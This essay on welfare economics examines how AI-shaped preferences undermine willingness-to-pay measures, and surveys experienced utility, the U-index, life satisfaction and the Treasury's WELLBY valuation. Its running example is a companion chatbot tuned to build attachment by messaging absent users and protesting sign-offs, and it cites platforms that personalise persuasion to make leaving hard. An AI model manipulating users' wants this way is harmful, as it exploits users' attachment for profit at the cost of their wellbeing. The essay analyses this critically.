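# Measuring welfare without relying on preferences in economies shaped by AI

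## Why satisfied preferences stop measuring welfare when AI shapes them

Welfare economics studies whether people are better off under one arrangement than under another. This requires a welfare standard, a rule for judging whether one state of the world is better for people than another. A transport ministry needs such a rule to choose between two bypass routes, and a regulator needs one to decide whether a new AI product has benefited its users. "Better for people" refers here only to how well a life is going for the person who lives it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes from how moral or beautiful that life is.

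Most economists judge welfare by preference satisfaction, meaning that a person is better off the more fully the world matches their preferences. They usually infer those preferences from choices or from willingness to pay (the most that someone would give up to have a thing). As the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli explains in *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022), a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not this brings them any pleasure. If a woman prefers that her old library stay open and it does, her preference is satisfied even if she has moved abroad and never hears about it.

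Economists first used desires as a proxy for welfare and later came to treat satisfying them as welfare itself, a history Heathwood (2014) summarizes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. In 1920, Arthur Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. Because he wanted something measurable, he proposed to measure those states indirectly, through desires and the money people would pay to satisfy them. Later economists kept the money measure but dropped the states of consciousness. By 1977, John Harsanyi was defending a principle of "preference autonomy", on which a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person.

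Measuring welfare by satisfied preferences lets an economist count a pound spent on opera the same as a pound spent on darts, without having an opinion about opera or the good life. It also relies on choices, which leave records. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend the standard more cautiously. They deny that welfare simply is preference satisfaction, but treat preferences as evidence of welfare that is reliable when people are pursuing their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. On this view, one can ask whether those conditions hold.

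The first welfare theorem, the best-known result in the field, also rests on this standard. If markets cover everything that people care about, nobody has the power to set prices, and people always want a little more of something, then every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. That means no rearrangement could make one person better off, by their own preferences, without making someone else worse off.

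The theorem takes those preferences as given. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) counts this among the assumptions that advanced AI unsettles and restates the theorem with added conditions about autonomy. Perrier holds that satisfying an induced preference is not worth the same to a person as satisfying one they formed themselves. A market can still be efficient relative to whatever people end up wanting, but that could be true even of a market that first made people want a thing and then sold it to them.

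### One app, two verdicts

Suppose a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, costs £10 a month after a free six-month trial. Before trying it, one user would have paid at most £5 a month. The developer has tuned the app to build attachment, so it brings up her worries unprompted, messages her when she has been away and protests when she signs off. After six months, she would pay up to £40 a month. Her surplus, the most she would pay minus the price, is £5 − £10 = −£5 a month by her earlier preference and £40 − £10 = £30 a month by her later one.

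With a million such users, the developer could report that consumers gain £360 million a year, while a critic using the same formula could report that they lose £60 million. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The monthly figures differ by £35 per user because the app raised the user's willingness to pay by that amount. Her £40 reflects a manufactured preference, which is one that a system produces or strengthens and then profits from satisfying or takes credit for satisfying.

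A rise like this can also reflect learning. People often underrate things they have never tried, and someone who goes from paying £5 to paying £40 for a language-learning app may have found out that it works. The later figure would then be better informed, but the payment data would look the same as for a rise that deserves suspicion.

*Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, by Voorhoeve, shows that the natural fix, a rule for choosing between the two preferences, runs into a lot of trouble even when nobody has manipulated anyone. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker, and would acquire a banker's values in the process. He scores each combination of circumstances and values from 0 (the worst, in his view) to 1 (the best). With his artist's values, he gives his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. Once he is a banker, he gives the banker's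 life 1.

If we judge each life by the values Paul has while living it, the change counts as a gain, from 0.8 to 1, and helping Paul stay the person he wants to be counts for less than turning him into someone easier to satisfy. If we use his present values instead, the change counts as a loss, from 0.8 to 0.3, and we give a contented banker a lower score because of values he no longer holds. Averaging over time has both faults. If Paul spends thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker who sees no point in art, the average still implies that evening classes in art appreciation would do him good.

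Voorhoeve allows that coercion, or the subversion of a person's powers of thought, might discredit the later view. That gives some reason to favour the £5 figure in the app case. But someone must still say which influences subvert judgement and which merely inform or charm, and the user's preferences can't settle that because they are what is in dispute. A sister paper to Perrier's, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), deals with the second welfare theorem, which concerns whether markets can reach any chosen efficient outcome. It calls for the missing rule, a "welfare selector" that fixes which of a person's preferences counts, and observes that this rule must hold steady even when someone can manipulate the context it depends on.

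Another repair keeps preferences but corrects them first. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes the preferences people actually have, the informed ones they can form with accurate information and some thought, and the ideal ones they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli defends the informed kind, which handles mistakes well. In an example of Heathwood's, a man craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he were told, he would probably lose the craving.

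Attachment is harder to correct for than ignorance. The app's user could read a full account of how the developer tuned it and still want to pay £40, much as a smoker can know the statistics and still want a cigarette. Whether that preference counts as evidence of welfare therefore depends heavily on how much information and reflection the standard requires. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, whom Fumagalli quotes, call notions such as complete information "inescapably normative". Fumagalli answers that these conditions come in degrees and can reasonably vary from one kind of choice to another. That seems fair for a mis-sold mortgage, but when a product is designed to change what its users want, the choice of conditions largely determines whether satisfying those wants counts as a welfare gain.

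Sugden would count opportunities instead of satisfied preferences. On his view, people do well when they can choose whatever they might come to want and are willing to pay for. Because he treats all of a person's actions, past and future, as equally her own, he gives the user's £40 choice the same respect as her £5 one. This avoids the puzzle of manufactured preferences, but mainly by leaving little ground for objecting to them. It is also a poor measure because, as Fumagalli points out, it cannot rank two sets of options unless one contains the other.

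### An old quarrel, and what AI adds to it

Economists were arguing about manufactured wants long before chatbots. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) wrote, "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He thought envy of neighbours and advertising created wants, and he compared economists who ignored these influences to a humanitarian raising money for more hospital beds while the town doctor runs over pedestrians to keep the beds full.

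Friedrich Hayek's reply, which the economics site Econlib ranks as the most fundamental criticism of the argument, began by conceding that most wants do not originate with the individual. People learn to want novels and symphonies because other people write them, and nobody concludes that literature is unimportant. Hayek added that no single producer can determine what consumers want, since each is only one influence among many. The first point still looks right. Education also gives people wants they would not otherwise have, and an outside origin does not by itself discredit those wants.

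In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) looked for a result that would not depend on choosing between old tastes and new ones. They concluded that markets produce too much taste-changing advertising even by the tastes people have after seeing it, and even when the advertiser's monopoly profits count as a benefit. The app shows how this could happen. Suppose the developer raises the monthly fee from £10 to £35 for users who are already attached. They get the same service, and each pays the developer £25 more a month. The developer is willing to spend money to bring this about, but for society as a whole that spending is waste, because the £25 is only a transfer.

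The result in *Advertising and Welfare* is less general than it looked. In a comment on the paper, Shapiro (1980) showed that it assumes goods were already allocated correctly before any advertising, judged by consumers' tastes after it. With more than one consumer, that is generally false, and advertising can then produce gains that the original analysis left out. The analysis therefore does not fully avoid having to choose between the earlier and later tastes.

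Hayek's second point, that a producer is only one of many influences on what a person wants, no longer holds once AI can tailor its influence to each person. An advertiser in 1958 showed everyone the same television advertisement and learned roughly, months later, whether it had worked. A single AI system can learn what a particular person responds to, change what that person wants and then supply it, perhaps within one conversation, and it can do this with millions of people at once. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes how a commercial platform may learn which emotional states increase engagement, personalise its persuasion accordingly and make leaving psychologically difficult.

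Prices can also become a poor measure of what people want even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers AI agents that shop on people's behalf. These agents make it easier to search and compare, which brings markets closer to the textbook ideal, but they work from an imperfect specification of what their owners want. If this causes enough errors, prices may stop reflecting how much people want one thing relative to another, and economists who infer preferences from purchases would be measuring the agents' guesses instead.

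A ban on influence would not solve this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. Schools shape desires on purpose, and most people are glad they do. Developers therefore face the economist's problem too. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes building AI to follow people's revealed preferences from building it to follow their ideal preferences, interests or values, and argues that learning from existing choices cannot be enough, since people can choose wrongly. A developer who trains an app on what users choose has adopted a welfare standard, even if no one at the company thinks of it that way.

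### The alternatives, and what to ask of them

Some alternatives rely on subjective well-being, meaning people's own reports of their feelings, their satisfaction with life and their sense of purpose. The evaluator asks the app's user how her evenings feel, or how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, instead of what she would pay. These measures can show that she is lonelier than she was in the spring, even if she would pay £40.

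The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, which focuses on what people have the real freedom to do and be. For the app's user, this includes whether she could still see her friends on a Friday if she wanted to, and whether she could drop the app without much distress. The approach is appealing partly because of the problem of adaptive preferences, which are wants that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get.

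Objective-list theories hold that things such as health, friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Voorhoeve recommends a roughly similar public standard, a list of goods that people with very different values can all recognise, including the conditions that let them keep or develop the values they want to have. Research on flourishing, the source of Ruan's proposed theory of value, aims to make such lists measurable through surveys and statistics.

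Three questions apply to each of these standards and to preference satisfaction. Can anyone measure it at reasonable cost and in a way that allows comparison between people? Can the system being judged distort the measurement? An app that can raise a user's willingness to pay might also be able to raise the score she gives her life. And whose choices does the standard allow others to override?

The last of these is paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interference against someone's will, with seatbelt laws as a standard example. *Internal and External Paternalism* also includes interference with a person's decision-making. This broader definition suits AI better because a chatbot can steer people without forbidding them anything.

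Preference satisfaction does well on measurement, because payments and choices are easy to record. It does badly on distortion, for the reasons above. It has an excellent and mostly deserved reputation for avoiding paternalism, but it avoids it only when nobody has to choose between preferences. A regulator who accepts the £40 figure leaves the app's user alone, but one who uses the £5 figure overrules her current preferences in favour of those she had six months ago.

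## Experienced utility and the measurement of how moments feel

A regulator who trusts neither the £5 figure nor the £40 one could ignore willingness to pay and measure how the user's days feel with and without the app. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out the theory behind such a measure. They separate two things that economists have called utility. Decision utility is the value of an option to a person, inferred from their choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts, added up over time, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789.

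Economists gave up Bentham's meaning of utility for two reasons. They thought that nobody could observe another person's pleasure, and that nobody needed to, because rational people who want to enjoy themselves will choose whatever they enjoy most. Kahneman and colleagues challenge the second reason with the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps, forgets the shock, and has no preference between the toasters the next morning. Measuring utility by his choices would therefore give the toasters equal value, even though one of them hurts him.

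Loudness and warmth are just as private as pleasure, and psychologists have measured both for decades. Different people's reports rise in similar ways as the sound or heat increases. Pleasure also has a natural zero, a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, much as lukewarm water feels neither hot nor cold.

### When moments can be added

The raw material is instant utility, the feeling at a single moment. To get from moments to a whole evening or a whole month, Kahneman and colleagues set three conditions:

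- Adding a stretch of neutral time to an experience does not change its total.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that, given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold if and only if experiences rank according to

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

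where u(t) is the feeling at time t and v converts ratings into amounts that can be added. The function v gives 0 for a neutral moment and never falls as the feeling improves. The integral is the area under the curve, counting the parts below zero as negative.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable v exists but doesn't specify it, and the choice of v can change whether an experience's total is positive or negative. Suppose the app's user rates her feelings from −5 to +5. She spends two hours chatting at +2 and then an hour at −3 after signing off. Taken at face value, her ratings total 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 = +1. If −3 on her scale is bad enough to count as −6, the total is −2. A further condition settles the choice of v. If adding the same amount to the ratings of two experiences, for the same length of time, never changes which one ranks higher, then equal steps on the scale are worth the same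 everywhere and the ratings themselves can be integrated.

The condition about replacing stretches applies to feelings, not activities. A strenuous walk is more appealing after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis, but the effect of the tennis should already show up in how the walk feels. For the app, ratings taken only during chats are not enough, because if Monday's chat leaves the user lonelier on Tuesday, the loss shows up in Tuesday's ratings.

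Under this formula, the order of moments makes no difference, so a year that starts badly and ends well scores the same as a year with the same moments in reverse. Many people would disagree, and Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that feelings are all that matters. They apply the theory only after a "separate value judgment" that experienced utility is relevant.

### Why asking afterwards gives a different answer

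Asking people afterwards how an experience was is much easier than recording how each moment feels, but their answers may barely reflect how long it lasted. In a Toronto hospital, researchers asked patients to rate their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and then to judge the whole procedure. The examinations varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13 minutes, but the correlation between duration and the overall judgement was only 0.03. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted the judgement much better, with a correlation of 0.67. Kahneman and colleagues call this pattern the "peak-end rule" and call the disregard for length "duration neglect". The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated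 to how long the procedure took, with a correlation of 0.05.

If the rule is right, extending a painful procedure with a milder period of discomfort should improve the memory of it. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) describes a randomised trial of this with 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place briefly after the examination. When patients ranked the procedure among seven other bad experiences, with 8 as the worst, this group gave it an average rank of 4.1, against 4.6 for the others. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, about half of all the patients returned for another colonoscopy, and the odds of returning were 1.41 times as high in the group with the longer procedure. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038).

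*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) provides more direct evidence on choice from a laboratory experiment. Participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one. This choice did not reflect a considered preference for more pain. In related experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people almost always picked the short trial when they saw hypothetical records of a short and a long one side by side.

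These were all brief, passive episodes, and the researchers warn against reading too much into them. Nobody has shown that people remember six months with a chatbot the way they remember a colonoscopy. Still, a user relies on memory when she renews her subscription or leaves a five-star review, and a warm goodbye could lead her to do either after a dull or anxious hour.

### Collecting the ratings

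Experience sampling relies very little on memory. Participants carry a device that prompts them several times a day to record where they are, what they were doing, who they are with and how strongly they feel each of several emotions. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) reports a study in which 228 people rated their happiness every 20 minutes during a working day. Cortisol, a stress hormone, was 32% lower in the happiest fifth than in the least happy fifth. This suggests that the ratings track something in the body, though it does not prove that the same rating means the same thing to everyone.

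Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues developed the Day Reconstruction Method because constant prompting is expensive and tiresome. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) introduced it with a sample of 909 employed women in Texas. Participants answered four packets of questions in order. They began with general questions about their lives, so that the diary wouldn't influence those answers, and then divided the previous day into episodes. For each episode, they wrote down when it began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom, and rated a list of feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). The last packet covered personality and work. The survey took 45 to 75 minutes, and participants received $75.

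The method still relies on memory, but only of particular events from the day before. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, checked it against a pattern from experience sampling that most people would not guess. Tiredness falls through the morning, is lowest around noon and then rises. The reconstructed diaries showed the same curve. General questions about enjoyment gave quite different results from the diaries. When the researchers asked women how much they liked each of 13 activities, childcare ranked second and socialising after work seventh. In the diaries of a similar sample, childcare ranked ninth and socialising after work first. People seem to answer the general question partly from their beliefs about what they ought to enjoy.

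For national surveys, Krueger and colleagues shortened the method to a telephone interview. Respondents describe the previous day and then rate six feelings for three randomly chosen 15-minute intervals, which adds about five minutes. The researchers completed 3,982 interviews across the United States, with a response rate of 37%.

### The U-index

All these ratings share a problem of scale use, the way a person turns an inner state into a number. One person's 4 for happiness may be another's 6. The U-index ("U" for unpleasant) gets around much of this by asking only which of a person's feelings was strongest. An episode counts as unpleasant if the highest rating for any negative feeling is above the highest rating for any positive one. The index is the share of time that such episodes take up:

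U-index = unpleasant time ÷ total time covered

The U-index can compare someone who never goes above 4 with someone who uses the whole scale, provided that each person applies a single private standard to both good and bad feelings. When Krueger and colleagues varied the order of questions in their telephone survey, average happiness was 4.35 if interviewers asked about it first and 3.99 if they asked about it last, but the order had no significant effect on the U-index.

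The women in the Texas study spent 17.7% of their time in an unpleasant state. They were in that state for 29% of the morning commute, 21% of their time at work and 7% of their time socialising after work. Kahneman and Krueger calculate that a tenth of the women accounted for 38% of the unpleasant time. A product could therefore look harmless on average while making a small group of users miserable.

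Suppose the app's user is awake for 16 hours and two of them are unpleasant. Her U-index is 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5%. After six months with the app, she spends an extra hour each evening worrying about what it said or waiting for it to write, so the index rises to 3 ÷ 16 = 18.75%. This increase of 6.25 percentage points is large, only slightly smaller than the gap of about 7 points between women aged 18 to 24 and those aged 45 to 64 in the Texas sample.

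The result would be 18.75% whether she spent that hour mildly irritated or in despair. An alternative measure, net affect, is the average rating of positive feelings minus the average rating of negative ones. It reflects intensity, but brings back the problem that people use rating scales differently.

The index also depends on which feelings are listed. The Texas calculation used three positive feelings and six negative ones, and loneliness was not among them. Because the index compares the highest positive rating with the highest negative one, adding "lonely" could only raise the measured share of unpleasant time or leave it unchanged. A regulator would have to settle the list before seeing the data, or each party to a dispute would argue for the adjectives that suited it.

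The index can also improve when someone loses sleep. If the user stays up an hour later for a pleasant chat, she is awake for 17 hours and her index falls from 12.5% to 2 ÷ 17 = 11.8%. Some of the effect of the lost sleep may appear the next day, because bad nights are associated with bad moods, but Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to include sleep properly.

### Wanting and liking

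Psychologists distinguish between wanting something (feeling drawn to it) and liking it (enjoying it when it comes). The two usually go together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that they depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, no longer sought out food, but still showed the usual signs of pleasure when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. People with an addiction can show the opposite pattern, strongly craving a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

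Decision utility measures how much people want something, whatever made them want it. If the companion app has trained its user to reach for her phone thirty times an evening, each reach looks like evidence that she values the app. Experience sampling would show whether she enjoys using it. The best reason to use experienced utility for products designed to be wanted is that it can reveal a gap between wanting and enjoying that sales and usage figures don't show.

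People can also want the wrong things because they predict badly what they will enjoy. In experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants failed to predict how their taste for ice cream, yoghurt or music would change over a week of daily eating or listening. A user deciding whether to start a free trial has to predict how she will feel over six months with a product that adapts to her, which is much harder.

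This does not mean that someone else should choose for her. Kahneman and colleagues say they reject one argument against paternalism, the claim that people generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse their power are better reasons to leave people alone.

The standard is also biased towards whatever is pleasant now. An effective language-learning app may often frustrate its user, while a companion that never disagrees may cause no frustration, so the companion would score better on the U-index in the short run. The learner might benefit years later, in conversations with her in-laws, but the measure would capture this only if someone were still sampling her days.

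### Losses that stop hurting

People get used to many changes, good and bad. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. In a study by Oswald and Powdthavee that Kahneman and Krueger discuss, average life satisfaction fell when people developed a moderate disability but had recovered fully two years later. After a severe disability, it recovered only partly. Momentary feelings can adapt as well. Researchers using experience sampling found no significant difference in average mood through the day between people on kidney dialysis and matched healthy people. Unemployment and chronic pain are harder to get used to.

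One explanation is that attention shifts. A newly disabled person thinks about the disability almost constantly, but later thinks about lunch and the news like everyone else. People also find substitutes, such as chess for football. A less comforting possibility is that patients recalibrate, so that a day that feels the same as one they once rated 3 now gets a 5. The theory assumes that the scale stays fixed. The U-index offers some protection because it compares feelings within the same episode, but it offers none if the ratings of good and bad feelings shift by different amounts.

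George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel, who both worked on the dialysis study, object to relying on experience alone. If patients' moods recover, a policy based only on mood would place little value on preventing kidney failure, beyond avoiding the bad early months and any lost years of life. Yet patients who feel fine from day to day still badly want their kidneys back, and it is hard to call that a mistake when they have lost travel, energy and control over their time. Loewenstein has argued more generally that much of what makes life worthwhile is not reflected in moment-to-moment happiness. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would supply any feelings a person liked, extends the same point.

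Paul Dolan and Kahneman drew nearly the opposite lesson from adaptation. Health services often value treatments by asking the public to imagine an illness and say what they would give up to avoid it. People tend to imagine becoming ill, and then judge years of illness by what the first week would be like. Dolan and Kahneman argued for giving weight to the experience of people who actually live with the condition. That would shift priority towards conditions that cause lasting suffering, such as chronic pain and depression, and away from those that mainly frighten healthy people. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explored the same idea for economic appraisal in general. They also discussed the focusing illusion, which is people's tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

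The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a loss that no longer hurts is still a loss. Dolan and Kahneman seem right that imagination is a poor guide to what illness feels like, and a health service that ignores this will misspend money. But the dialysis case is a strong reason not to use experience as the only standard. The app's user might drift away from her friends over a year, until she had nobody to call if her mother died. If she got used to this, she might report evenings as pleasant as before, and her U-index would be back at 12.5%.

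### What a regulator would need

Experience data on the app should come from everyone who started the free trial. People who hated the app have left, so surveying only current subscribers would make it look better than it is. Prompts asking people how they feel should arrive throughout the day from a source other than the app. Non-response could also bias the results, because someone absorbed in a chat, or too low to care, may ignore the prompt.

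The number of people matters more than the number of prompts per person. Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 12.5% to 18.75%, at the usual 5% significance level. If every answer were independent, this would take about 525 sampled moments in each group. But answers from the same person resemble one another. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between them, three prompts per person would require about 245 people in each group. Six prompts a day for a week, which is 14 times as many prompts per person, would still require about 115 people. Detecting an extra quarter of an hour of unpleasant time, instead of an extra hour, would take about 14 times as many people.

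Choosing the comparison group is the hardest part. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because lonely people may be more likely to download a companion. Random assignment solves that, and a regulator could do it in two ways. It could make some new applicants wait six months for access, which would measure the effect of starting to use the app. Or it could pay some existing users to stop for a few weeks, as researchers have done with social media, which would measure the effect of stopping. If the app builds attachment, people who stop could go through something like withdrawal. If so, they would feel worse, and in a short trial their distress would look like evidence that the app had been doing them good.

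## Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

A record of how moments feel leaves out what a person thinks of her life as a whole. The app's user might enjoy her evenings and still think her life is going badly because she has lost touch with her friends. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the UK's official surveys, asks people for that judgement directly: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

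The best-known international comparison uses the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Respondents picture a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and say where they stand on it. Each respondent decides what the best and worst lives would be, so someone with a modest idea of the best possible life may give a higher score than a more ambitious person with a similar life.

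The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the opening chapter of its latest guidelines for statistical offices, distinguishes life evaluations, such as life satisfaction, from affect (how people feel at a particular time) and eudaimonia (roughly, the sense that one's life is worthwhile). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) notes that many analysts prefer life satisfaction because it combines emotions with a judgement of how life compares with a person's goals and with other people's achievements. It therefore captures more than mood, but a person's score can also rise because they have lowered their goals.

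Close to 90% of OECD countries now collect life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD has cut its recommended core to three questions, which cover life satisfaction, whether the things one does are worthwhile, and pain. It advises statistical offices to interview at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000 or more, and to ask these questions early in the survey, well away from questions about income or politics. It also recommends labelling only the two ends of the scale, because intermediate labels such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently. People give higher scores over the telephone than face to face, and several studies have found lower scores online, so a country could record a fall in satisfaction just by moving its survey to the web.

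The main source of ladder data is the Gallup World Poll, which typically interviews more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries each year. Each published score averages three years of answers (Our World in Data, *Self-reported life satisfaction*, 2026). Finland came first in the 2026 ranking with 7.764 (Workplace Insight, *Finland is yet again the world's happiest country. UK and Canada slide*, 2026). The ranking uses only life evaluations, and the same report covers worry, anger and positive emotions separately.

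### How the Treasury values a WELLBY

A WELLBY, short for "wellbeing-adjusted life year", is one point on a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale, for one person, for one year. The UK Treasury's method has two steps:

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × people × years

money value = WELLBYs × £13,000

In the Treasury's example, a randomised trial finds that a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person per year.

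Estimating the change is the hardest part. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that, across 47 countries, 15-year-olds who use social media lightly are more satisfied with their lives than those who use it heavily, but this may be partly because dissatisfied teenagers spend more time on it. HM Treasury therefore has most confidence in well-designed randomised trials, followed by natural experiments. It has much less confidence in estimates of how a small change, such as a few extra cinema trips, affects overall life satisfaction.

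The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates, both in 2019 prices. The lower one starts from the Treasury's value of £70,158 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the guidance assumes that a life no better than death would rate 1. A QALY is therefore worth 7 points, and one point is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023.

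The choice of 1 as the point at which people are indifferent between living and dying is a judgement call. A small British study put that point at about 2, which would make a WELLBY worth £11,693. The Treasury thought 2 was probably too high, because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than die by suicide.

The higher estimate comes from the relationship between income and life satisfaction. Satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so an extra £1,000 adds less for someone who already earns a lot. The guidance uses a coefficient of 1.96, so a 1% rise in income adds about 0.02 points. At average earnings of £30,673, a point of life satisfaction is worth £30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649. The Treasury rounds the two estimates to £10,000 and £16,000 and recommends testing results at both. It applies the same value to everyone regardless of income, for reasons of equity.

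The lower estimate still depends on preferences, because the value of a QALY comes from studies of what people say they would pay to avoid risks to their lives and health. A regulator who wants to avoid relying on preferences can leave out the second step and rank policies by how many WELLBYs they produce per pound spent.

By mid-2026, the Treasury had not announced a new figure. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* (2025) still gives £13,000. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. Her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), pointed to the 2021 document and to a February 2026 update of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, but announced no revision.

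Analysts must still convert the figure to current prices. They multiply it by the ratio of current prices to 2019 prices, and then by the same ratio for real GDP per head, raised to the power of 1.3. They adjust for GDP because a point of satisfaction is worth more money to richer people. If prices had risen by 30% since 2019 and real GDP per head by 2%, a WELLBY would be worth about £17,300.

### A million users and 0.05 points

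Suppose a randomised trial finds that the companion app lowers its users' life satisfaction by an average of 0.05 points for a year. With a million users, that is 50,000 WELLBYs, or £650 million. Suppose also that economists settle on a willingness to pay of £20 a month, between the £5 that the user would have paid before the trial and the £40 she would pay after it. At a price of £10, consumer surplus is £120 million a year. (Both amounts are in 2019 prices.)

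The £120 million surplus and the £650 million loss in life satisfaction are rival estimates of the same thing, so subtracting one from the other to get a net loss of £530 million would be wrong. A trial of the whole app already includes users' enjoyment of it in the life-satisfaction figure, and adding the surplus would count that enjoyment twice. The subtraction would be right only if the life-satisfaction figure covered just the side effects that users ignored when deciding what the app was worth to them.

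Still, subtracting the surplus is the treatment that favours the developer most, so it shows how robust the verdict is. The table gives the value at which each input, with the others unchanged, would reduce the loss to £120 million.

| Input | Value in the case | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per user | 0.05 points | 0.009 points |
| Number of users with that loss | 1,000,000 | about 185,000 |
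| Duration of the loss | one year | about ten weeks |
| Value of a WELLBY | £13,000 | £2,400 |

Across the official range of values for a WELLBY, the loss is between £500 million and £800 million, so disputing the money value would not help the developer. Using the £40 figure instead of the £20 one would not help either, since it raises the surplus only to £360 million. With the £5 figure, the surplus is negative, so both measures show a loss.

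The estimated effect is much less certain. If individual life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial with 5,000 people in each group that found a fall of 0.05 points would have a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.03. In money, that is anything from a loss of about £1.7 billion to a gain of about £370 million. A trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05. A developer with a million users could run such a trial quite easily, but a regulator probably couldn't unless it had the power to make the developer cooperate.

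An average loss of 0.05 points can come from much larger losses among a few people. In its guidance, the Treasury associates moving from "occasionally" to "hardly ever" lonely with a gain of 0.7 points, though it acknowledges that the causality is unclear. If one user in fourteen moved the other way and lost 0.7 points, and nobody else changed, the average loss would be 0.05.

Life-satisfaction values and willingness to pay can differ even when nobody has shaped anyone's preferences. The Treasury discusses a study for the water company Anglian Water in which the WELLBY method valued a sewage flood inside a home at £145,220. The comparable figure from asking customers to value a lower risk of flooding was £101,500. One possible reason is that the first figure reflects floods people lived through, while the second reflects hypothetical ones.

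### How an average can be reversed

Multiplying life satisfaction points by £13,000 assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. The Treasury's guidance states both assumptions. If either is wrong, the estimated size of an average change, and possibly its direction, could be wrong.

Suppose every user rates their life satisfaction at 7. A year later, half of them answer 5 and half answer 8, so the average score has fallen to 6.5. But if going from 7 to 8 is a bigger improvement than going from 5 to 7, the users who moved up gained more than the others lost, and average well-being has risen. We can't rule this out from the answers alone, which show only that 8 is better than 7 and 7 is better than 5. Any relabelling of the scale that keeps this order fits the answers equally well.

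Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that a standard statistical repair does not solve the problem. Economists often assume that the answers reflect an underlying level of happiness, H, which follows a bell curve within each group. Suppose group A has the higher mean, μA > μB, and group B is more spread out, σB > σA. Since only the order matters, we can replace H with exp(cH) for any positive c, which stretches the top of the scale. A group's average then becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so a wider spread raises it, and B overtakes A once

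c > 2(μA − μB) ÷ (σB² − σA²)

If A is more spread out, the function −exp(−cH), which stretches the bottom of the scale, reverses the ranking instead. The ranking is safe from such reversals only when the two variances are exactly equal, which is almost never true of real groups.

How much stretching it takes to reverse the ranking depends on the means and standard deviations. With means of 0.1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, c only has to exceed 0.95. If the second standard deviation is 1.01 instead, c has to be about 10, and a person one unit happier than another would count as having roughly 21,000 times as much happiness. That is too implausible for the second reversal to be a concern.

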